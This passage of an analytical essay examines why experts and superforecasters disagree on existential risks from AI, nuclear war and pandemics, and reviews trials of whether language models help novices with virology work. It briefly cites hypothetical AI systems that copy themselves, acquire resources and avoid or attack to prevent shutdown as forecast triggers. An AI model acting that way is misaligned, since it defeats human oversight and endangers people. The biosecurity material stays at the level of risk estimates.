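The nuclear questions allow a cleaner test of what specialist knowledge contributed. Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and so did experts from other fields, who were generalists about nuclear war. The general existential risk experts said 7.24%. Knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore can't be what separated the specialists from the superforecasters on this question. Something the experts had in common is a more likely explanation. Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that many of them had a general view of how fragile the world is.

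Effective altruism probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known writers on existential risk, put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1% within a century. The nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55%. If they had been repeating the movement's views, their estimate should have been lower.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the results suggested that a forecasting tournament is a natural hobby for superforecasters, but that academics who spend months debating human extinction with strangers are likely to be unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody measured this selection effect, but it would raise the experts' estimates in every field, which is the pattern in the data.

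The superforecasters also had a shared background, as members of a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years. They beat the experts at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. In both groups, the people who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. The scores are therefore a weak reason to prefer the low figures.

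### Numbers people had already seen

In a public survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. An answer that can change by a factor of several hundred thousand with the wording contains very little information about extinction.

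One of the institute's employees thought tournament participants were less vulnerable to this, since most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody has tested the participants for it. The background material for the AI questions cited previous estimates, several of them 5%, and at least one participant suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the highest estimate a sensible person could give.

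Anchoring on published numbers may well have affected the level of the estimates, but it explains the gap between the groups less well, because both could read the same material. Anchoring would separate them only if the specialists stayed closer to the published figures than the superforecasters did, and in the nuclear case the specialists went well above Ord's figure.

### What counts as a precedent

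The superforecasters' reliance on base rates could also explain the gap. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, found that the groups gave similar answers to questions with a clear historical record, such as those on global warming and the number of health emergencies the World Health Organization declares. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

Natural pandemics have a long enough historical record to show how each group used it. The teams usually put the base rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of 20% to 24% by 2100. Both groups then adjusted downwards, mostly because of modern medicine. The specialists ended at 8.14%, more than a third of the chance implied by the base rate. The superforecasters moved further from the historical record, to 3.63%, or about a sixth. Alexander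 considers both reasonable.

Participants disagreed about which events to count when estimating the base rate of nuclear catastrophe. Many said the rate was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some excluded even those because they considered a world war exceptional. One team reported that these choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

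Some participants used the rule of three, by which n years without an event make it about 95% certain that the yearly chance is below 3/n. For 77 years that upper limit is 3.9%, which is compatible with a yearly risk of 3% or of one in a billion. Others listed Cold War near misses and estimated the probability that each would have led to war. People with higher forecasts tended to give near misses more weight. Starting with base rates therefore doesn't settle the estimate, because forecasters still have to choose the precedents, and the worried and unworried participants chose different ones.

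### What they expected from AI

The superforecasters might have given low figures for AI only because they doubted that anyone would build very powerful systems. The institute tested this in its final survey by asking people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree.

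| Chance of extinction | Specialists | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% | 9 times |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 times |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 times |

The first row differs from the main results because it includes only survey respondents. Question wording also varied, so the comparison is approximate. Assuming that AGI is developed closes only part of the gap between the two groups. Extending the forecast by another century closes much more of it, which means the superforecasters expected the harm to come later.

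Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought about half the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. Alexander reports that many of McCluskey's fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Newspaper headlines had carried exaggerated promises about AI for 75 years.

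The superforecasters' suspicion that AI progress would be slow has proved largely wrong so far. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI had reportedly spent $63 million on GPT-4 by early 2023. Teams with low risk estimates also argued that people would defend themselves, that governments would keep AI away from critical systems, and that a hostile system would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Teams with high estimates replied that AI would get control of critical systems because it was so efficient, that a system might attack to prevent people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

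The argument about remote places explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The superforecasters gave roughly an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would end in extinction, close to the specialists' 25%. They were much more sceptical than the specialists that AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

### Why months of argument moved so few people

Two people who consider each other equally well informed and honest should move their estimates closer together when they learn that they disagree. A superforecaster who put extinction from AI at 0.38% and gave the specialists' 3% equal weight would move to about 1.1%, the geometric mean of the two. Hardly any participants did this, even among the most active.

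Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the results were unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable, so it doesn't show that anyone reasoned carelessly.

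Participants' accounts suggest more ordinary reasons for the disagreement. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, but McCluskey, a participant, would have preferred to spend the time on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. Participants held their discussions in written comments and mostly knew each other by anonymous usernames. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. McCluskey also noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. His one clear success came when he referred someone who thought AI could never understand causes to Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning.

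### Twenty-two people and one question

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again under better conditions. It brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, and Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, is the journal version.

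The two groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The concerned group's median was about 25% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed four possible explanations for this gap in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The groups might not have engaged with each other properly, or they might have had different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, or different views of the world that had little to do with AI.

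Karger rejects the explanation that the two groups disagree because they hadn't engaged with each other. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on one subject and, in his judgement, understood each other's arguments by the end, yet their views barely changed. He regretted having to reject the explanation that they disagree about the near future, because time could settle that kind of disagreement. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and the best of these would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

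One such event was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Their figures have to be consistent with each other, so

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

where x is their estimate if the event doesn't happen. That makes x about 0.09%. A sceptic therefore expected to reach 2030 having learned almost nothing. The concerned group would also have changed its estimate substantially if two major powers had gone to war for at least a year, because it expected a war to speed up investment in AI.

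The two groups gave similar forecasts on some questions, despite their different headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, as well as the loss of half the population combined with a large fall in wellbeing.

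Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. This is plausible and consistent with the earlier survey's figures for 2200. But a thousand years is long enough for a sceptic to give a 30% chance to almost any large misfortune she can't rule out, so the two groups' agreement over that period may partly reflect shared ignorance. If the groups mainly disagree about timing, a sceptic has less reason to oppose safety research than her 0.1% estimate suggests, though she has good reason to think it less urgent.

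### Nuclear war, with a bigger sample

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found a gap between ordinary nuclear specialists and superforecasters that recruitment through effective altruism could not easily explain. The study asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%. The typical specialist or superforecaster spent nine hours on the two surveys.

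The fivefold gap is larger than the twofold gap in the tournament, so it doesn't seem to result from whom the tournament recruited. Specialists may still have gone into the field because they were worried. Those with higher estimates mentioned wars involving nuclear powers, new weapons technology and the decline of arms control treaties, while those with lower estimates stressed how long deterrence had worked.

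The superforecasters' figures in the two studies are hard to reconcile. In 2022 their median chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050 was 1.83%. Two years later the median for 10 million deaths by 2045 was 1%, though a disaster 80 times smaller should be more likely. The shorter period explains only part of this, since 1.83% over 28 years is about 1.4% over 21 years at a constant risk. The two samples of superforecasters were not the same, but a method accurate to within a few tenths of a percentage point shouldn't depend so much on who is asked. The specialists' figures are at least in the right order, at 3.4% for the larger disaster and 5% for the smaller.

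The groups were closer on what to do. Williams and colleagues described six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states and reviews to find ways a launch could happen by mistake. The median specialist thought all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. Williams and colleagues also asked how much $500 million would raise the chance that governments would set up the network. The specialists thought the chance would rise from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk by a quarter. The superforecasters thought the chance would rise from 10% to 18%, and that the network would cut the risk by 15%.

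By the specialists' figures, the money would save at least 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 10 million = 12,500 lives on average, or $40,000 per life. By the superforecasters' figures, it would save 0.08 × 0.15 × 0.01 × 10 million = 1,200 lives, or about $417,000 per life. Although the two results differ tenfold, both justify the spending if an official values a life at $10 million. Multiplying medians is crude, but the superforecasters' estimate of lives saved would have to be about 24 times too high to reverse this conclusion.

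Similarly, when the organisers asked participants in 2022 how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential catastrophes, or assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. In the final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention.

### AI experts in 2026

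The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 round, which asked how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts here, so their low figures for very large disasters don't reflect a general reluctance to expect harm from AI.

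The institute's summary gives only the experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. It gives them for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI remains a capable assistant and a rapid one in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
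| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, with no assumption about progress. The 2026 panel's estimate was lower even for a future with rapid progress. For that future, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Its estimate for slow progress was about the same as the superforecasters' in 2022. AI has advanced much faster since 2022 than either group in the tournament expected, so one would expect specialists' estimates to have risen. The most likely explanation is that the tournament's AI specialists were more worried than the wider field, though some people may also have become less worried after four years of living with capable models.

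*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about safety were the least concerned, so the overall level of concern depends on which experts are surveyed. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it is just as possible that people who already worry are more likely to learn the arguments, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

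### AI experts on weapons and inequality

The 272 experts in MIT's Delphi study also judged its 24 AI risks assuming that governments and companies made sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The number of risks with at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

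An AI researcher knows what the next systems will probably be able to do, which helps in judging these risks. But whether AI causes catastrophic inequality also depends on how quickly firms replace workers, which new jobs appear and what governments do with taxes and benefits. On these questions she is a generalist without a forecaster's training. She is also a generalist on whether someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model can build a weapon with it. Members of a Delphi study share knowledge, so one labour economist can correct many engineers if they recognise that she knows more. If nobody on the panel has the knowledge, the rounds of feedback only bring the guesses closer together.

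The MIT panel's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe and are independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they would all occur in the same circumstances, it could be as low as 10%. The institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of a major AI harm event by 2031, using the same $100 billion threshold for damage and a far lower one for deaths. MIT's broader definition of catastrophe and its use of means instead of medians probably explain part of the difference. An official who wants to know about weapons would learn more from a smaller group that included people who have worked on them.

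### What the models answer

Language models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on short-range questions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put one survey question to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026. The models had to estimate the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

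The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and a much wider spread, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the models' answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's estimate but raised the upper end of its uncertainty range.

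Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent judgements. The question and its published results were probably in their training data, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also influence models' answers about AI when they train them to behave well. The estimates might be more informative if models first worked through the stages of a catastrophe, but Kauk asked for a number and a short justification. He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the 10% figure persists. Without such a test, averaging the 241 answers adds very little, because models that learned from the same polls are likely to make the same mistakes.

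## Biological threats from language models

Unlike forecasts of human extinction, some forecasts about AI and biology can already be checked. Over the past two years, specialists and superforecasters have predicted how well language models would do on a test of laboratory problem-solving and how much they would help beginners in a real laboratory. Both groups were wrong both times, and their errors on the two questions were in opposite directions.

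### A threshold already crossed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The specialists' expertise fit the subject much better than that of the 14 specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most of the 46 had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and the specialists' median was 0.3%.

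The institute then described 13 abilities that language models might acquire and asked how the risk in 2028 would change if tests in the first three months of 2026 showed that models had them. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out what went wrong in an experiment. The specialists' median for that scenario was 1.5%, five times their baseline estimate. The superforecasters' answers were similar, although the two groups had differed widely on extinction.

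Someone who gave both of those median answers must have thought the scenario unlikely. If P is the chance that a model reaches the threshold in time, and x is the risk if none does, then

0.3% = P × 1.5% + (1 − P) × x

Since x can't be negative, P can't be more than 20%. Most participants put the date after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of its conditions, on long written questions about biological threats.

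This question was about how fast language models improve, so neither the virologists nor the superforecasters were specialists in it. Neither group in the 2022 tournament had expected such fast progress on benchmarks, though the tournament's AI specialists came closer. The survey participants also had to guess how well the teams of virologists would perform, because the institute measured the teams only after the survey.

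The specialists thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast for 2028 was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous answers and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

### What the virology test measures

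SecureBio, a Massachusetts non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question poses a practical problem, and the person or model must pick all the true statements about it from a list. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists answered parts of the test and averaged 22%. By early 2026 the newest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

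The strict scoring exaggerates models' real advantage over virologists. Suppose a question has five statements, and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors. She gets the whole question right only 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get the whole question right 59% of the time, almost three times her score.

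The virologists also worked under conditions unlike those in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up but not ask a colleague. In a laboratory, they could ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of general skill in virology but little evidence of knowledge of weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions, compared with 322 in the newspaper's account, and 172 of the 279 require an image. A developer whose model reads only text can use only the other 107, so the model's score isn't comparable with a score on the whole test.

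A more basic limit is that the model is given a problem only after someone has noticed it and described it in a virologist's terms. A beginner may not know that her experiment has failed, or which of the things she did are worth mentioning.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, another Massachusetts non-profit, ran the largest published test of whether models help beginners do hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

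Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and language models and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released, with their safety filters switched off. Both groups worked in the same well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions on how to reach them. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

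The trial had five tasks that together model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by the share of people who completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that there were so few successes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. By a standard calculation, the models' plausible effect ranged from lowering the success rate by about ten percentage points to raising it by about seven. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large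 benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

Other measurements suggest that models helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the other group. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

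Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to language models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without access came to think models would have helped them more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Two in five participants with access never showed a model a photograph of their work. Those who used models more did no better at cell culture.

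The trial also provides mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. Practitioners describe cell culture as a skill that people learn beside an experienced colleague, yet more than half of the beginners without models learned it from videos and web pages in eight weeks, which the trial's planners had not expected. But only about 1 in 20 participants completed all three core tasks, which fits the practitioners' view that each stage is another chance to fail. The trial was also easier than real life in some respects, since participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work.

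### Who expected what

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians for the share of participants who would complete the three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Number | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
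| Biosecurity specialists | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8.2% | 16.2% |
| All | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group's median estimate was too high, and the virologists' was the furthest off. They had long experience of the work, yet they overestimated how well beginners would do without language models by a factor of more than four.

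The samples are small, and the usual statistical tests don't show clear differences between the groups. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups didn't really differ, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 on the group with models and 0.179 on the group without. Comparing superforecasters with all the specialists gave 0.239 and 0.727, respectively. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so they may understate a difference between medians. In more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' resamples of their data, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity specialists and then the virologists.

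A footnote contains better evidence. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 participants by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial and looked at the top fifth, which was 15 people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity specialists, and none were virologists, although 17 of the 77 participants were. A random group of 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of a fifth was arbitrary, though, and one trial can't show that virologists would be the worst judges of the next one.

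The virologists mostly misjudged how hard the work is for beginners. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.33, from 30% to 40%. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Both groups' estimates fall within the trial's wide margin of error, from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial can't show which group judged the models better. But the superforecasters were far closer on the difficulty of the work, which practitioners are supposed to know best.

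A likely reason is that the beginners virologists meet are not like those in the trial. Students in a virology laboratory have chosen the subject and have a supervisor who corrects their mistakes, and the trial's participants had neither advantage. The trial's planners also overestimated the participants' chance of success, even though they had consulted experts and run pilots. According to the argument for specialists, outsiders will overestimate the chance of success because they don't know which step is hard, but in this case the people who could do every step overestimated it most.

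### What the result did to estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

That median is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which the specialists said that a model matching the best virologists by early 2026 would raise the risk for 2028 to 1.5%. Models had already done this when the second panel answered, but its median was no higher than the first panel's initial estimate, despite a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The panels had different members, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, conditional forecasts seem to overstate how much people will change their minds when the condition is met. Perhaps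 those who saw models pass the test found that little else had changed and decided that the test mattered less than they had thought.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also became much more similar after participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

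The same people estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with models. By these estimates, making beginners five times as successful would only about double the risk. This makes sense if they regard laboratory skill as one barrier among several.

### The same models at a desk

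Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio published a second study of beginners in February 2026. Participants worked only at computers, on eight sets of biosecurity questions and tasks. Ten people with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer task, either with models or without them, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

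Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four tests that specialists had also taken, the beginners with models beat the specialists, who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% and the virologists scored 22%. The beginners often had much more time than the specialists, which favored them in the comparison. Some beginners also had experience in evaluating language models, and all participants knew which group they were in.

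Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain why the study found a large benefit and the trial found almost none. But the tasks differed. Participants in the study were given questions that stated the problem, and they were finished once they had chosen or written a good answer. Beginners in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, and they still had to carry out the work after getting a correct answer.

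Models on their own often did better than beginners who used them. On the virology test, the newest models alone scored about twice as high as beginners with a model's help, although the newest ones came out after the study. The beginners evidently overruled good advice or failed to get it. Learning to rely on the models may improve beginners' results, but only where the models are right.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before starting the manual work in one core task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and the right method for combining them, which took no manual skill. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several items, only some of them right. According to their notebooks, only 29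 went on to use a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

In the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials (21%) managed the manual work, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) in the new count. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of hand skills, held the beginners back. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with. Two of the institutions involved also have a stake in the findings, since SecureBio makes the virology test and both SecureBio and RAND study this danger professionally, but the analysis is specific enough to check. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

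### Help for people who already know some biology

Wrong answers from a model are a bigger obstacle for people who can't recognise them. Suppose a job needs ten pieces of advice and a model gets each right 90% of the time. Someone who follows all of them blindly has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of making no mistakes. Someone who knows enough to catch two in three mistakes cuts the error rate to 3.3% and has a 71% chance, about twice as high. That person can also ask better questions, which would raise the chance further.

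Some researchers think the help models give trained people matters more than the help they give beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from models than complete novices do. It adds that specialists in neighbouring fields may use models to work in a subject they don't know, while specialists in the subject itself would mostly gain speed and breadth. Subject specialists need the least help, but they also start closest to being able to do harm.

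Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology gained more from the models, but this is weak evidence because they excluded anyone with much laboratory experience. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by a collaborator on the Hong trial of why such trials are harder than trials with beginners. It is difficult to recruit teams of specialists, to define success in novel research, and to oversee potentially dangerous work. Specialists also vary more than beginners, from recent graduates to professors with twenty years of practice, so a trial would need many people at each level of experience to average out the differences.

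Tests of AI agents, which act on their own instead of answering questions, offer some indirect evidence. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models at RAND with specialised biological software that normally takes expertise to run. Many models scored about 80% when asked to name a suitable program for a given purpose, but they did worse when the question was part of a realistic project. In case studies with two programs, most models could run them sometimes but not reliably. Developers' safeguards often blocked the riskier requests.

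Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology they put into the instructions, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks, but not consistently, and on one task many models did worse. This seems to count against the idea that trained people gain more. But the agents mostly failed at handling data and operating the software, which extra biology wouldn't fix, so a programmer might have helped them more than a biologist.

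A test from September 2026 suggests that experience in choosing the next experiment does help. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) of the start-up Gamow Labs took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave five AI agents the evidence that the scientists had at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision, and the worst met 18%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist can supply such a hint, but a beginner usually can't.

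### One analyst's model of a lone attacker

Righetti's risk model puts numbers on this question of who would benefit. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers only individuals and very small groups who might start an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training
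- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at 20%
- the number of deaths if it does, for which his median is 2.5 million

He then asks what happens if AI becomes good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. His test for the laboratory part is a trial in which models enable an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. These are his estimates for the three groups, with the share of capable attempts that each would account for:

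| Training | People | Able now | Able with AI coaching | Share of attempts now | Share with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 53% | 9% |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 35% | 69% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |

The last two columns follow from Righetti's figures for how many people would try, which are all below one in a million a year. Those figures reflect the practitioners' point that few people want to carry out such an attack. David Manheim told Transformer that most people are "busy". Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of people without a doctorate who try. Multiplying his numbers gives about one capable attempt every 60 years now and one every five years with AI coaching, without accounting for attempts that are stopped or attacks that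 fail to spread.

On these estimates, the biggest change comes from the large group of people who know some science but are not professional virologists, because a ten-percentage-point gain among 20 million people adds two million who could do the work. If AI helped only people with doctorates, the number of capable attempts would rise by about half, compared with an elevenfold rise if it helped everyone.

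Righetti estimates that AI coaching would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, if nobody added safeguards. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. The average number of deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the coaching and 0.6% with it.

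The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The reviewers were responding to Righetti's report and filling in a model he had designed, so his numbers probably influenced theirs, and they had little room to disagree about which steps to include. His results are also close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% and 1.5%, but the estimates are not independent, because he drew on a forecasting survey that the institute helped run.

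Experts could also disagree widely about the inputs. Righetti's model starts with about 89,000 people who could engineer a virus and get past the obstacles. Olvera's two specialists differed by a factor of a hundred or more on how many people in the United States could misuse viral genomes. They were counting something narrower, but if the lower estimate of 40 to 70 also applied to Righetti's model, his baseline would shrink more than a thousandfold. The model's merit is that critics can see exactly which figure to dispute.

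In the Active Site trial, which Righetti also worked on, the plausible range for the effect stops at about seven points. Models from mid-2025 therefore seem to have fallen short of his ten-point threshold, at least for people who worked alone for eight weeks on simplified tasks. According to METR's account, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. Someone with a strong motive would have more than eight weeks and could practise with the models at home, which the trial did not allow, but would also have to work in secret without a well-stocked laboratory.

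### One belief behind two mistakes

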